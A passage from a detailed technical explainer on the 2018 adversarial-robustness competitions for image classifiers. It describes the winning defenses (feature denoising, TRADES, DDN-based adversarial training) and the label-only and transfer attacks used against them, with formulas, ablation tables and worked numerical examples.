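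Such a patch helped because all-or-nothing scoring capped a defense's score at its accuracy against the strongest attack. Without the noise and the jigsaw rule, the team's own attack would have limited its defense to about 2%. The same attack had fooled both of the best 2017 defenses on at least 99.9% of images. If other entrants again put preprocessing in front of public networks, that attack alone would be enough to explain why so many of them scored below 1%.

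The patched defense finished third, but its score was below 10%. Its accuracy of 42% to 44% against the two strongest attacks in the team's tests poorly predicted its score in a contest where a defense got credit for an image only if all 48 attacks on it failed.

### Denoising inside the network

The winning defense left the image unaltered. Xie and colleagues studied what happens inside a network when an attack succeeds. A convolutional network turns an image into a series of feature maps, grids of numbers that show where the network has detected something. In one example, a network mistook an attacked image of a digital clock for a space heater. A feature map from the middle of the network was active mainly around the clock in the original image, but all over the attacked one, including in areas with nothing of interest.

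In 2017, TSAIL had described the same growth of noise from layer to layer and responded by cleaning the pixels. Xie and colleagues added blocks that clean the feature maps and trained them together with the rest of the network. They concede that they could not measure the noise in a way that was comparable across networks, so the pictures of cleaner feature maps illustrate the idea without proving it.

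Each block works in three steps. The first is an operation called non-local means, which replaces the features $x_i$ at position $i$ with a weighted average over all positions in the map:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{C(x)}\sum_{j} f(x_i, x_j)\, x_j$$

In the version that did best, the weights depend on how well two positions match:

$$f(x_i, x_j) = e^{\theta(x_i)^T \phi(x_j)/\sqrt{d}}, \qquad C(x) = \sum_j f(x_i, x_j)$$

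The functions $\theta$ and $\phi$ are learned transformations of the features, and $d$ is the number of channels, or features at each position. Dividing by $C(x)$ makes the weights add up to 1. The whole calculation is the same as self-attention in the transformer networks used for translation. If an attack has raised a feature to 8 at one position, and two matching positions have a value of 2, weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 bring the 8 down to 5. An ordinary blur would average the position with its neighbours even if they showed something different.

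The second step is a 1 × 1 convolution, which mixes the channels at each position without looking at other positions. Finally, a skip connection adds the result to the block's original input:

$$z_i = x_i + W y_i$$

Here $W$ is the learned matrix of the convolution. Averaging removes useful detail along with noise, so the block keeps the original features through a skip connection and uses the convolution to learn how much of the average to add. Without the skip connection the network failed to train, and without the convolution it lost several points of accuracy under attack.

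### Training on 128 graphics cards

The team trained the network only on adversarial examples. For each batch of images, it ran 30 steps of PGD against the current network towards a randomly chosen wrong label, with ε = 16 and a step size of 1, and then updated the network's weights once. The attack started from a random point within the budget in 80% of the batches and from the unaltered images in the other 20%.

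With 30 attack steps for each update, this takes roughly 30 times as much computation as ordinary training. The team used 128 Nvidia V100 GPUs, with 32 images on each. Training a ResNet-152 without denoising blocks took about 52 hours, or about 6,700 GPU-hours.

Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unaltered images. A ResNet-152 correctly classified 78.9% of the ordinary ImageNet validation images after normal training and 62.3% after adversarial training. Adding four denoising blocks raised the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 65.3%.

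For the contest, the team used a related network, ResNeXt-101, and put a denoising block after every residual block, the basic unit of such networks. It classified each image once, without averaging over several networks or versions of the picture. It labelled 50.6% of the secret images correctly under all 48 attacks. TSAIL came second with 40.8%, and none of the roughly twenty other entries reached 10%.

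### How much came from the blocks

To find out what the blocks had contributed, Xie and colleagues attacked several versions of their ResNet-152 with the five best attacks of 2017. They used ImageNet validation images, a budget of 32 and the all-or-nothing score. All the versions had the same kind of adversarial training:

| Network | All-or-nothing score |
|---|---|
| ResNet-152 without denoising blocks | 43.1% |
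| With four empty blocks (convolution and skip connection only) | 44.1% |
| With four non-local blocks, simpler weights | 46.2% |
| With four non-local blocks, the weights described above | 46.4% |
| With a non-local block after every residual block | 49.5% |

The network had most of its robustness without any denoising. The plain version scored 43.1%, although its training had covered perturbations only half as large as those in the test. The 2017 winner got almost nothing right in the same test. The test did not include a ResNet-152 with normal training, so it doesn't exactly isolate the effect of adversarial training. But the best set of denoising blocks added only 6.4 points, while the contest winner finished more than 40 points ahead of third place.

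Only part of the 6.4 points came from denoising. Four empty blocks added one point, presumably because they gave the network more parameters. Non-local averaging in those four blocks added another 2.3 points. Simpler operations that average only over nearby positions, such as mean and median filters, scored between 43.6% and 44.4%, not convincingly better than the empty blocks.

The remaining 3.1 points came from increasing the number of denoising blocks from four to 50, one for each residual block in a ResNet-152. Xie and colleagues did not test 50 empty blocks, so some of that gain may be due to the extra parameters. In normally trained networks tested on unaltered images, four denoising blocks made no significant difference, which suggests that the blocks do something specific to attacked images.

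The winner also had the advantage that nobody outside its team had a copy of its network. Attackers could include the five public adversarially trained networks in their attacks, as Sharma and colleagues did in the targeted track. The best baseline of 2017 had also led until its weights became public. The 2018 winners, however, had run their own white-box tests, in which their network kept a substantial part of its accuracy.

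## The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge: rules and winning attacks

Unlike the attacks in the 2017 contest and CAAD 2018, an attack in the Adversarial Vision Challenge could send an image to the defense, get back a label and use it to adjust the image to fool that model.

The organizers, Brendel and colleagues, gave attacks access only to the label for two reasons. Deployed systems rarely reveal gradients or confidence scores to outsiders. Defenders can also easily mask both, so an attack that depends on them may fail even against a model that isn't robust. The label is harder to mask because a classifier has to return the right one to be useful.

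Three of the organizers, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, had already demonstrated the difference in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They tested defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the outputs of a first and leaves the second network's gradients close to zero. FGSM failed completely against the distilled networks, but a label-only attack still worked. On handwritten digits, distillation raised the median squared perturbation the attack needed by only 17%. On the small photographs in CIFAR-10, it more than doubled that figure, but the perturbations were still tiny.

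An attack program could query each model and react to its outputs, but its author had to write it without seeing the other entrants' defenses, so these attacks were not fully adaptive.

### Small images and consistent answers

The organizers thought that full ImageNet would require too much computation for many people to take part, and that CIFAR-10 pictures were too small for even humans to recognize reliably, so they chose Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 pictures of 64 × 64 pixels in 200 of ImageNet's classes. For testing, they collected new photographs and gave entrants 500 of them for development. In their final report, they gave the number of secret test images as 600, which seems inconsistent with their description of two development rounds on 200 different images each and a final on 500 more.

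The main rules were:

- An attack could query the model with up to 1,000 images of its own making for each test image.
- A model had to give the same answer every time it received the same image.
- A model had to process one image at a time and keep no memory of earlier ones.
- A model had 40 milliseconds per image on a Tesla K80 graphics card, and an attack had 900 seconds per ten images.

The second rule excluded defenses like iyswim's random resizing and padding from 2017. One of the organizers' three baseline models added noise inside the network, but the noise was frozen.

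Without the third rule, a model could have stored the original picture when an attack first sent it and given every later variant the same label. The rule also prevented models from detecting that someone was sending hundreds of nearly identical pictures, as a real online service could.

Attacks had 90 seconds per image, compared with five seconds on the same type of card in the 2017 contest. Even if a model took its full 40 milliseconds for each of the 1,000 queries, the attack had 50 seconds left for its own calculations.

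The robust model track had 352 participants, the untargeted attack track 96 and the targeted attack track 63. The challenge drew more defenders and fewer attackers than the 2017 contest. Participants made well over 3,000 submissions in total. The rules encouraged this by letting teams submit up to five entries per track per day and testing each entry against the five best opponents at the time on 200 validation images. Entrants in 2017 had received feedback only three times.

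### How the organizers scored models and attacks

Instead of fixing a budget and counting errors, the organizers measured how large a perturbation an attack needed. Let $d(s, \hat{s}_a(s,m))$ be the L2 distance between test image $s$ and the altered image that attack $a$ produced against model $m$. With $A_5$ as the five best attacks and $S$ as the set of test images, the score of a model was

$$\text{ModelScore}_m = \operatorname*{median}_{s \in S}\; \min_{a \in A_5} d\left(s, \hat{s}_a(s, m)\right)$$

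If the five attacks fool a model on one picture with perturbations of size 3.1, 2.4, 5.0, 2.9 and 4.2, only the smallest, 2.4, counts. The model's score is the median of these minimum distances over all the pictures, and a higher score is better.

A smaller perturbation that none of the five attacks found may also fool the model. The score is therefore an upper limit on the model's typical robustness, as the average score was in 2017. It is a tighter kind of limit because it uses only the most damaging attack on each image.

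For an attack, the organizers pooled its distances over all the images and the five best models, $M_5$:

$$\text{AttackScore}_a = \operatorname{median}\left\{d\left(s, \hat{s}_a(s,m)\right) : s \in S,\; m \in M_5\right\}$$

An attack's score was the median of 2,500 distances, from 500 images and five models, and lower was better. When an attack failed, the organizers recorded the distance from the test image to a uniform grey picture. A few failures hardly affected the median, but an attack that failed more than half the time would have had a very poor score.

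The host site, crowdAI, later became AIcrowd. The leaderboard on AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)* no longer shows names, but it lists the five best scores as 1.600, 1.639, 2.124, 2.224 and 2.293. These scores must assume pixel values from 0 to 1, since on the 0–255 scale a distance of 1.6 would mean changing only two or three values by one level. An L2 distance of 1.6 equals changing each of the image's 12,288 values by about 3.7 levels out of 255. The top two attacks had nearly the same score, while the third needed perturbations about 30% larger.

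### From 925 GPU-days to 82

The scoring rule was circular, because finding the five best models required the five best attacks and vice versa. Testing every attack against every model would solve this, but at a high cost. For 100 attacks, 100 models and 200 images, with 1,000 queries of 40 milliseconds each, the computation could take

$$100 \times 100 \times 200 \times 1{,}000 \times 0.04 \text{ s} = 8 \times 10^7 \text{ s} \approx 925 \text{ GPU-days}$$

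The organizers ran elimination rounds instead. They started with every pairing on just ten images, dropped the worse half of the attacks and of the models, and tested the rest on 20 images. They kept halving the field until ten of each remained, and ran those on all 200 images to find the top five. Halving both sides leaves a quarter of the pairings, so a round with twice as many images still costs half as much as the one before:

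| Stage | Pairings | Images | Maximum GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 × 100 | 10 | 46.3 |
| Best half | 50 × 50 | 20 | 23.1 |
| Top ten | 10 × 10 | 200 | 9.3 |

These three stages add up to about 79 GPU-days. Brendel and colleagues put the total at no more than 82, which leaves about three for the cuts between 50 and ten. Their estimate apparently leaves out a step in the development rounds, when the organizers re-scored every submission on the 200 validation images. With five opponents per submission, this step could take roughly another 90 GPU-days.

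The organizers used the same procedure for the final, with 500 secret images in the last stage. Amazon provided $65,000 worth of computing for the evaluations. To save computing, the organizers based the first cut on ten images, which could easily eliminate a middling entry by bad luck but was much less likely to eliminate one of the best.

### The Boundary Attack

The most important baseline attack the organizers supplied was the Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues introduced in 2017. It starts from a picture that the classifier already gets wrong and moves towards the original, whereas the gradient attacks in the earlier contests start from the original and move away until the classifier fails. The starting picture can be random noise if the attack is untargeted, or any picture that the model places in the target class if it is targeted.

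Each step has two parts:

1. The attack moves the current image in a random direction, then adjusts it so that its distance from the original is unchanged. In effect, the image slides sideways along a sphere centred on the original.
2. If the model still gives a wrong label, the attack moves the image slightly closer to the original and queries the model again. If the label is still wrong, it keeps the new image.

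Suppose the current image is at a distance of 10 from the original. The attack moves it sideways by 1 and then towards the original by 1% of the distance, querying the model after each move. If both queries return a wrong label, the new distance is 9.9. If a query returns the correct label, the attack discards the move and tries another direction. Over many steps, the image follows the decision boundary to a point close to the original.

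The attack adjusts its two step sizes as it runs. Close up, the boundary is almost flat, so about half of the random sideways steps should land on the wrong-label side. If far fewer do, the boundary curves noticeably over the length of a step, and the attack takes shorter steps. If half or more do, it takes longer ones. It adjusts the inward step in a similar way.

With enough queries, the Boundary Attack does about as well as attacks that use gradients. On an ordinary ResNet-50, its median squared perturbation was less than half that of the Carlini-Wagner attack and about a third larger than DeepFool's. But it needed about 1.2 million queries per image to converge, 1,200 times the challenge's limit.

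A later test shows how much the query limit matters. Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, ran the Boundary Attack against SphereFace, a face recognition network. The remaining distortion was 0.023 after 1,000 queries, 0.0007 after 10,000 and 0.000019 after 100,000. An attacker limited to 1,000 queries needed a better method than taking unguided steps from a random starting point.

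The best entrants got around this by using substitute networks, whose gradients they could compute, to suggest where to search:

| Team | Untargeted | Targeted | Substitute networks | How the attack used the target's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JeromeR | 1st | 3rd | 11, six of them adversarially trained | Searched along 22 directions, then ran the Boundary Attack |
| csy530216 | 2nd | – | The organizers' adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Evolutionary search |
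| Petuum-CMU | 3rd | 1st | One or two, all adversarially trained | Checked candidate images |
| ttbrunner | – | 2nd | The organizers' ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 | Boundary Attack with biased steps |

### Searching along borrowed directions

JeromeR was the team of Jérôme Rony and Luiz Gustavo Hafemann at ÉTS Montreal. Their attack used each substitute model only to get a direction, and queried the target model to find how far to move in that direction. A substitute may give the right direction but the wrong distance to the target's decision boundary.

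Rony and Hafemann explain in *NIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge*, the notes to their published code, that their attack took two directions from each substitute model. One was the gradient of the loss at the original image. The other pointed from the original image to the adversarial example found by the team's own gradient attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN). The 11 substitutes gave 22 directions in total.

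Along each direction, the attack tried a short perturbation and lengthened it exponentially until the target's label changed, then narrowed down the crossing point by repeated halving. For example, it might try lengths of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2 and find that only the last succeeds. The boundary then lies between 1.6 and 3.2, and five more queries would narrow that interval to 0.05. At 11 queries per direction, all 22 would take 242 queries and leave about 750 for the Boundary Attack, which refined the shortest successful perturbation. (The lengths here are invented.)

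DDN suited this plan because it looks for the adversarial example nearest the original image, instead of the most damaging one within a fixed distance. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) contrasts it with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which minimizes a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a measure of how far the classifier is from failing. The best weight varies greatly from image to image, so the Carlini-Wagner attack has to search for it, which takes thousands of iterations.

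DDN has no such weight. At each iteration it takes a step along the gradient and then rescales the whole perturbation to a set length. If the current image already fools the classifier, the new length is 5% shorter than the last, and otherwise it is 5% longer:

$$\epsilon_k = \begin{cases}(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon_{k-1} & \text{if } \tilde{x}_{k-1} \text{ fools the classifier}\\ (1+\gamma)\,\epsilon_{k-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad \tilde{x}_k = x + \epsilon_k \frac{\delta_k}{\|\delta_k\|_2}$$

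Here $\gamma = 0.05$ and $\delta_k$ is the perturbation after the gradient step. The gradient determines the perturbation's direction, and a yes-or-no test determines its length. Once the attack reaches the boundary, the length goes up and down around it.

Rony and colleagues compared the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with full access to an Inception v3 network:

| Attack | Success rate | Median L2 | Time for 1,000 images |
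|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, up to 9 × 10,000 iterations | 100% | 0.398 | 35.5 hours |
| DeepFool, up to 100 iterations | 98.5% | 0.266 | not comparable |
| DDN, 100 iterations | 99.6% | 0.323 | 10 minutes |
| DDN, 1,000 iterations | 100% | 0.319 | 1.6 hours |

DeepFool had the smallest median perturbation but failed on 1.5% of the images. In the team's other tests, it did much worse against adversarially trained networks, the kind that mattered most in the challenge. DDN was also fast enough to run during training, so the team could use it to make robust substitute models.

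In the targeted track, JeromeR's search along borrowed directions often found no image with the required label, in which case the attack used a training picture from the target class. The team finished third.

### Targeted attacks through robust substitutes

Petuum-CMU, a team from the company Petuum and Carnegie Mellon University, won the targeted track with a simpler attack. It trained a ResNet-34 and a ResNet-152 with the same form of adversarial training as its winning defense and averaged their logits. It then attacked this pair with DeepFool, PGD and a single-step gradient attack, and kept whichever successful image was closest to the original. In the untargeted track it used only a ResNet-34.

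In the team's outline of the algorithm, the target model appears only where the attack checks whether an image has worked, so it is unclear how many of the 1,000 queries the attack used, and most of its strength probably came from the substitutes. The team ran several attacks because it expected the target models to have different weaknesses on different classes.

In 2017, targeted images had hardly transferred at all, yet a year later a team won the targeted track by relying heavily on transfer.

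The rules account for some of the change, since the challenge had only 200 classes and set no limit on the size of a perturbation. The substitutes probably also helped, because Petuum-CMU's were trained on iterated attacks, while the public adversarially trained networks of 2017 were trained mainly on single-step attacks. The team found that attacks transferred best from a substitute that balanced accuracy on unaltered pictures against accuracy under attack, so the most robust network was not necessarily the best choice.

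Targeted perturbations were still much larger than untargeted ones. Brendel and colleagues show examples of the smallest perturbations that the top five targeted attacks found against the winning defenses. These contain recognizable parts of the target class, such as dog faces or pieces of pizza.

### An evolutionary search in 300 dimensions

The team csy530216 (Shuyu Cheng and Yinpeng Dong of Tsinghua University) came second in the untargeted track. Dong had led the work on TSAIL's momentum method. This time the team used transfer only to find a starting image, which it computed on the organizers' adversarially trained ResNet-50. It then ran a random search similar to the Boundary Attack, but with fewer directions to explore.

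A random search is inefficient in high dimensions because nearly every random direction is almost perpendicular to the line from the current image to the original. By Pythagoras' theorem, a perpendicular step of length 1 increases a distance of 10 from the original to √101, or about 10.05.

Dong and colleagues put this into a theorem. Let $z$ be a random step with mean zero and covariance $\sigma^2 C$ in $n$ dimensions, and let $\lambda_{max}$ and $\lambda_{min}$ be the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $C$. The probability that the step improves the current adversarial image $\tilde{x}$ is at most

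$$\frac{4\,\lambda_{max}\,\|\tilde{x} - x\|^2}{\sigma^2\,\lambda_{min}^2\,n^2}$$

For steps of a given spread, an attack may therefore need a number of attempts proportional to $n^2$ for each success. To remedy this, the challenge entry first moved a fraction μ of the way to the original picture, then added random noise, and finally rescaled the result so that its distance from the original was exactly $1-\mu$ times the old one. Each success thus shortened the perturbation by a fraction μ. With μ fixed at 1%, 100 successes would reduce it to 37% of its starting length.

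The attack periodically multiplied μ by $\exp(P - 1/5)$, where $P$ is the share of recent attempts that succeeded, to bring the success rate to about one in five. μ grew by 22% if 40% of those attempts had succeeded and shrank by 18% if none had.

The team cut the search from 12,288 dimensions to 300 by drawing random noise on a 10 × 10 grid with three colour channels, enlarging it smoothly to 40 × 40 pixels and placing it in the middle of the 64 × 64 picture. The team assumed that the main object is usually in the middle and that smooth noise gives better search directions. The second assumption fits the success of smoothed gradients in CAAD 2018.

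The attack also learned which of the 300 values were worth changing. After each success it updated a running record $p$ of the successful steps and used it to adjust the variance $c_{ii}$ of each value's future noise:

$$p \leftarrow (1-c_c)\,p + \sqrt{c_c(2-c_c)}\,\frac{z}{\sigma}, \qquad c_{ii} \leftarrow (1-c_{cov})\,c_{ii} + c_{cov}\,p_i^2$$

with $c_c = 0.01$ and $c_{cov} = 0.001$. If successful steps keep moving one value in the same direction, its entry in $p$ grows and the attack makes larger changes there. This is a simplified version of covariance matrix adaptation, a standard method for optimizing a function without gradients. The full method also tracks how each pair of values varies together, which takes too much memory and computation for large images.

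If the leaderboard order matches the final ranking, this attack scored 1.639 with a single public substitute, while JeromeR scored 1.600 with 11. Using queries efficiently could make up for most of the disadvantage of having fewer substitutes.

### Random steps with two biases

Thomas Brunner and Frederik Diehl of fortiss, a research institute in Munich, came second in the targeted track as ttbrunner. They kept the Boundary Attack's procedure but changed the distribution of its random steps to sample promising directions more often.

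One bias in Brunner and Diehl's attack favoured smooth patterns. The winners of 2017 had used denoisers and random transformations, which tend to remove fine detail, so Brunner and Diehl reasoned that broad patterns would be more likely to survive such defenses. They replaced independent noise at each pixel with Perlin noise, a cloud-like random pattern from computer graphics, and reported a large gain in query efficiency.

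The other bias came from the gradient of a substitute model. At each step, the attack computed this gradient, projected it onto the plane of the Boundary Attack's sideways steps, and shifted its random samples slightly towards the result. PGD on a substitute relies entirely on the substitute's gradient, so an error in the substitute can misdirect the whole attack. The biased attack still explored other directions through the random part of each step, and it kept or rejected the step based on the target's label.

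The team could therefore use poor substitute models. It combined the organizers' ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 baselines, while most other attackers used networks they had carefully trained themselves.

The team that finished fourth in both attack tracks also started with a substitute model. Its attack, which *Curls & Whey* (2019) describes, transfers an image from the substitute to the target and then removes unnecessary noise. With ResNet-18 as the substitute and Inception v3 as the target, it reached a median L2 distance of 9.3, compared with 31.3 for the Boundary Attack.

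### Why adversarially trained substitutes gave better directions

JeromeR and Petuum-CMU independently reported that robust substitutes produced better attacks. JeromeR gave one example, with an adversarially trained DenseNet-161 as the target and two versions of ResNet-101 as substitutes, one ordinary and one adversarially trained. The target's decision boundary was much closer along the gradient of the adversarially trained substitute than along the gradient of the ordinary one. Neither team published a comparison of its contest entry with and without robust substitutes.

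Tramèr and colleagues had found the opposite in 2017, but single-step training had masked their network's gradients. Training on iterated attacks makes such masking much harder, so the resulting network's gradients are more likely to point to features that other networks also use.

Later research supports the two teams on a larger scale. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 network architectures adversarially and compared them with ordinary versions of the same architectures. For the main test, they computed perturbations with ε = 16 on four small networks of each kind and transferred them to eight larger networks of each kind, using 2,000 ImageNet pictures. The table shows the average accuracy of the target networks, so a lower figure means a more successful attack:

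| Substitute | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Robust substitutes lowered accuracy by a further 35 percentage points on robust targets but by only six on ordinary ones. Much of their advantage therefore seems to come from resembling the target. That resemblance would have been especially useful in the challenge, because an attack's score depended on the five best models and all three winning defenses used adversarial training.

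Substitute networks trained on only mildly perturbed images often work best, so more robustness does not always help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, attribute this to a trade-off between how smooth the substitute is and how similar its gradients are to the target's. Improving one while ignoring the other may worsen transfer, which fits Petuum-CMU's advice to balance ordinary accuracy against robustness.

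## The winning defenses of the Adversarial Vision Challenge

The three winners of the defense track all relied on adversarial training, and none of them described a denoiser or filter in front of the classifier. They differed mainly in how they chose the altered images to train on. Brendel and colleagues include each team's account of its method:

| Place | Team | Altered images used in training | Networks submitted |
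|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Petuum-CMU | Those that most change the network's own prediction | ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 |
| 2nd | Wilson | PGD images, plus transferred images that only just fool a robust network | Two ResNet-18s and an Inception v4 |
| 3rd | JeromeR | The closest adversarial example that the DDN attack can find | One ResNeXt-50 |

### Two sources of error

Petuum-CMU named its method TRADES, for "TRadeoff-inspired Adversarial DEfense via Surrogate-loss minimization". *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) derives it for a two-class classifier. The label $Y$ is +1 or −1, and the network gives image $X$ a score $f(X)$ whose sign is the predicted class.

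The robust error $R_{rob}$ is the probability that at least one image within ε of $X$ gets the wrong label. This can happen in two ways. Either the network already gets $X$ wrong, or it gets $X$ right but $X$ lies within ε of the decision boundary. The two cases don't overlap, so their probabilities add up:

$$R_{rob}(f) = R_{nat}(f) + R_{bdy}(f)$$

Here $R_{nat}$ is the ordinary error and $R_{bdy}$ is the boundary error. If a network mislabels 20 of 100 pictures and correctly labels another 30 that lie within ε of the boundary, its robust error is 50%. The robust error is never smaller than the ordinary error; a misprint in the organizers' report reverses this inequality.

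Reducing one error can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which each image is a single number between 0 and 1. They divide this range into strips of width ε and label them alternately −1 and +1. A classifier that labels every strip correctly makes no ordinary errors, but every point is within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers +1 is wrong half the time, but it has no boundary for an attacker to cross, so its robust error is also 50%.

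### From the two errors to a training loss

Training needs a gradient, and a count of mistakes doesn't provide one because it changes in jumps. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace each error with a smooth loss $\phi$ that is never smaller than the count. For the boundary error, this takes three steps:

$$\begin{aligned}
R_{bdy}(f) &\le \Pr\left[X \text{ lies within } \varepsilon \text{ of the boundary}\right] \\
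&= \mathbb{E}\,\max_{\|X'-X\|\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\left[f(X')\,f(X)/\lambda < 0\right] \\
&\le \mathbb{E}\,\max_{\|X'-X\|\le\varepsilon} \phi\left(f(X')\,f(X)/\lambda\right)
\end{aligned}$$

The first line drops the condition that the network was right about $X$. The second uses the fact that two scores with opposite signs have a negative product, which stays negative when divided by a positive number $\lambda$. The third replaces the yes-or-no test with $\phi$.

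The true label drops out in the first step, so the remaining term depends only on whether the network makes the same prediction for $X$ and $X'$. A team could therefore also compute it on unlabelled pictures.

For the ordinary error, Zhang and colleagues use an older theorem about losses of this kind. Together, the two parts give

$$R_{rob}(f) - R^*_{nat} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\left(R_\phi(f) - R^*_\phi\right) + \mathbb{E}\,\max_{\|X'-X\|\le\varepsilon} \phi\left(f(X')\,f(X)/\lambda\right)$$

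where $R_\phi(f)$ is the average of $\phi(f(X)Y)$, an asterisk marks the lowest value that any classifier could reach, and $\psi$ is a function that depends on the choice of $\phi$. Zhang and colleagues prove that nobody can tighten this bound for all possible data at once. On handwritten 1s and 3s, the two sides differed by less than 0.007, though that is an easy task on which their network's robust accuracy exceeded 99%.

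For practical training, they leave out $\psi^{-1}$ and use a loss $L$ that works with any number of classes, such as cross-entropy:

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\left\{ L\left(f(X), Y\right) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|X'-X\|\le\varepsilon} L\left(f(X), f(X')\right)\right\}$$

The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second penalizes the network for changing its answer when someone alters the image, and 1/λ sets the weight of this penalty. The theorem covers only two classes and includes $\psi^{-1}$, so it motivates this loss but does not provide a guarantee for a network with 200 classes.

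### The loss in numbers

Take a photograph of a dog and two networks that must choose between "dog" and "cat". Network A is more accurate on the original picture, but an attack changes its answer. Network B is less sure of itself but steadier. With invented probabilities, and with cross-entropy measured against the prediction for the original picture, the loss works out as follows:

| | Network A | Network B |
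|---|---|---|
| Probability of "dog", original picture | 80% | 70% |
| Probability of "dog", altered picture | 40% | 65% |
| First term | 0.223 | 0.357 |
| Second term, before weighting | 0.835 | 0.616 |
| Total loss with 1/λ = 0.1 | 0.307 | 0.418 |
| Total loss with 1/λ = 6 | 5.23 | 4.06 |

For network A, the first term is −ln 0.8 = 0.223, and the second is −(0.8 ln 0.4 + 0.2 ln 0.6) = 0.835. The loss is lower for A when the weight is small and lower for B when it is large.

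The same thing happens with real networks. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different values of the weight 1/λ and attacked each one with 20 steps of PGD. Raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 1 increased accuracy under attack from 26.5% to 44.7% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0%. Raising it further to 5 increased accuracy under attack by only six more points and lowered ordinary accuracy by another five.

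TRADES finds $X'$ during training by running PGD on the second term. It starts from a very slightly noisy copy of the image, because at the original image the two predictions are identical and the gradient is zero. Standard adversarial training instead looks for the image with the highest loss on the true label.

One of the organizers' baselines, a ResNet-50, already used a related method called adversarial logit pairing. This method trains on the labels of both original and altered images and adds a penalty for the L2 distance between their logits. TRADES instead searches for the image that most changes the prediction, and measures the change with a loss that its theory supports.

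### The winning entry and its margin

Petuum-CMU trained its three ResNets separately and summed their logits, weighting ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 by 0.25 each and ResNet-152 by 0.5, as much as the other two combined. For example, if the two smaller networks score "cat" above "dog" by 1 and 0.5, and ResNet-152 scores "dog" above "cat" by 2, the weighted sum is 0.625 higher for "dog".

The team reports that it beat the runner-up by 11.41% in "mean" L2 distance, but the organizers defined a model's score as a median, which can differ considerably from the mean. Zhang and colleagues may have computed a separate mean, but they probably used the word loosely for the official score. AIcrowd does much the same on its page for the untargeted track, where it says that smaller perturbations "on average" earn a better score and then defines the score as a median.

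The winner's margin over the runner-up was small in absolute terms. The organizers measured distances with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, according to their code page, bethgelab's *NIPS Adversarial Vision Challenge*. If the runner-up scored 1.5, which is plausible because the best attack had a median of 1.6 across the top five models, the winner would have scored 1.67. Spread evenly over the image, the winner's score would correspond to a change of 3.8 levels out of 255 per pixel value, and the runner-up's to 3.5.

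The entries also differed in the size and number of their networks, so the margin doesn't measure the benefit of TRADES alone. The team's CIFAR-10 tests give a cleaner comparison because they used the same architecture for TRADES and standard PGD training. With 1/λ = 6, TRADES kept 56.6% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 47.0% for standard PGD training. With 1/λ = 1, the lead was only about two points, but the TRADES network was also slightly more accurate on unaltered pictures. Later attacks lowered the 56.6% figure to 52.9%, according to the code page of Zhang, Yu and colleagues.

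Petuum-CMU won even though its own attack was one of the five that determined the scores. That attack used a ResNet-34 trained with TRADES as its substitute, and perturbations made with a robust substitute can greatly reduce the accuracy of robust targets. In the CIFAR-10 tests, a TRADES network classified 87.6% of images correctly when the perturbations came from an ordinary network, but only 70.1% when they came from a PGD-trained one.

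### Wilson: transferred images that only just succeed

Team Wilson (Xuefei Ning, Wenshuo Li and Yu Wang of Tsinghua University) combined white-box and transferred images in training. It prepared the transferred images in advance:

1. The team trained a first robust network on PGD images alone, with a budget of 4 and a step size of 1.
2. It trained two ordinary networks, VGG11 and Inception v4, and added the organizers' ResNet-18 as a third source of gradients.
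3. It altered each training picture step by step, following the gradients of these source networks, and stopped as soon as the first robust network got the picture wrong.
4. It mixed the results with fresh PGD images in every training batch.

Ensemble adversarial training, from Tramèr and colleagues, also uses other networks to produce training images, but it takes at most two steps and doesn't check whether the attack has worked. Wilson's version adapts the strength of the attack to the picture by stopping once the robust network is fooled. If one picture takes two steps and another takes eight, the maximum length of the first perturbation is a quarter of the maximum for the second. The team tried hard to make transferred images work without stopping early, but found no improvement.

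The team also trained networks jointly, in what it called mutual adversarial training. At each turn, one network $i$ receives the altered picture while the others receive the original. Network $i$ then pays a penalty for differing from the others' average answer:

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(\operatorname{mean}_{j \ne i}\; p_j(x)\;\middle\|\; p_i(x^{adv})\right)$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. If two other networks give "dog" 90% and 70% on the original picture, network $i$ should give "dog" 80% on the altered one. The second term of TRADES is similar, but it trains the network to match its own prediction.

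Joint training looked promising on CIFAR-10 but brought only a marginal gain on Tiny ImageNet, so it probably contributed little to the team's second-place finish. The team submitted three networks because averaging them recovered some of the accuracy on unaltered images that was lost in adversarial training. It ran all its experiments on a single consumer graphics card, a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti.

### JeromeR: training at the boundary

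JeromeR used its own DDN attack to produce training images. In each training step, the network learns to give the right label to the closest adversarial example that DDN finds. If the perturbation is longer than a limit ε, the method shortens it to ε.

Suppose the nearest adversarial example is at a distance of 0.7 from the original image and ε is 2. PGD training would search for the most damaging image within a distance of 2, which is usually close to 2 away. DDN training uses the example at 0.7, just past the decision boundary, and pushes the boundary outwards a little at a time. Once the boundary is more than 2 away, the perturbation is shortened to 2, and the network trains on an image it already classifies correctly.

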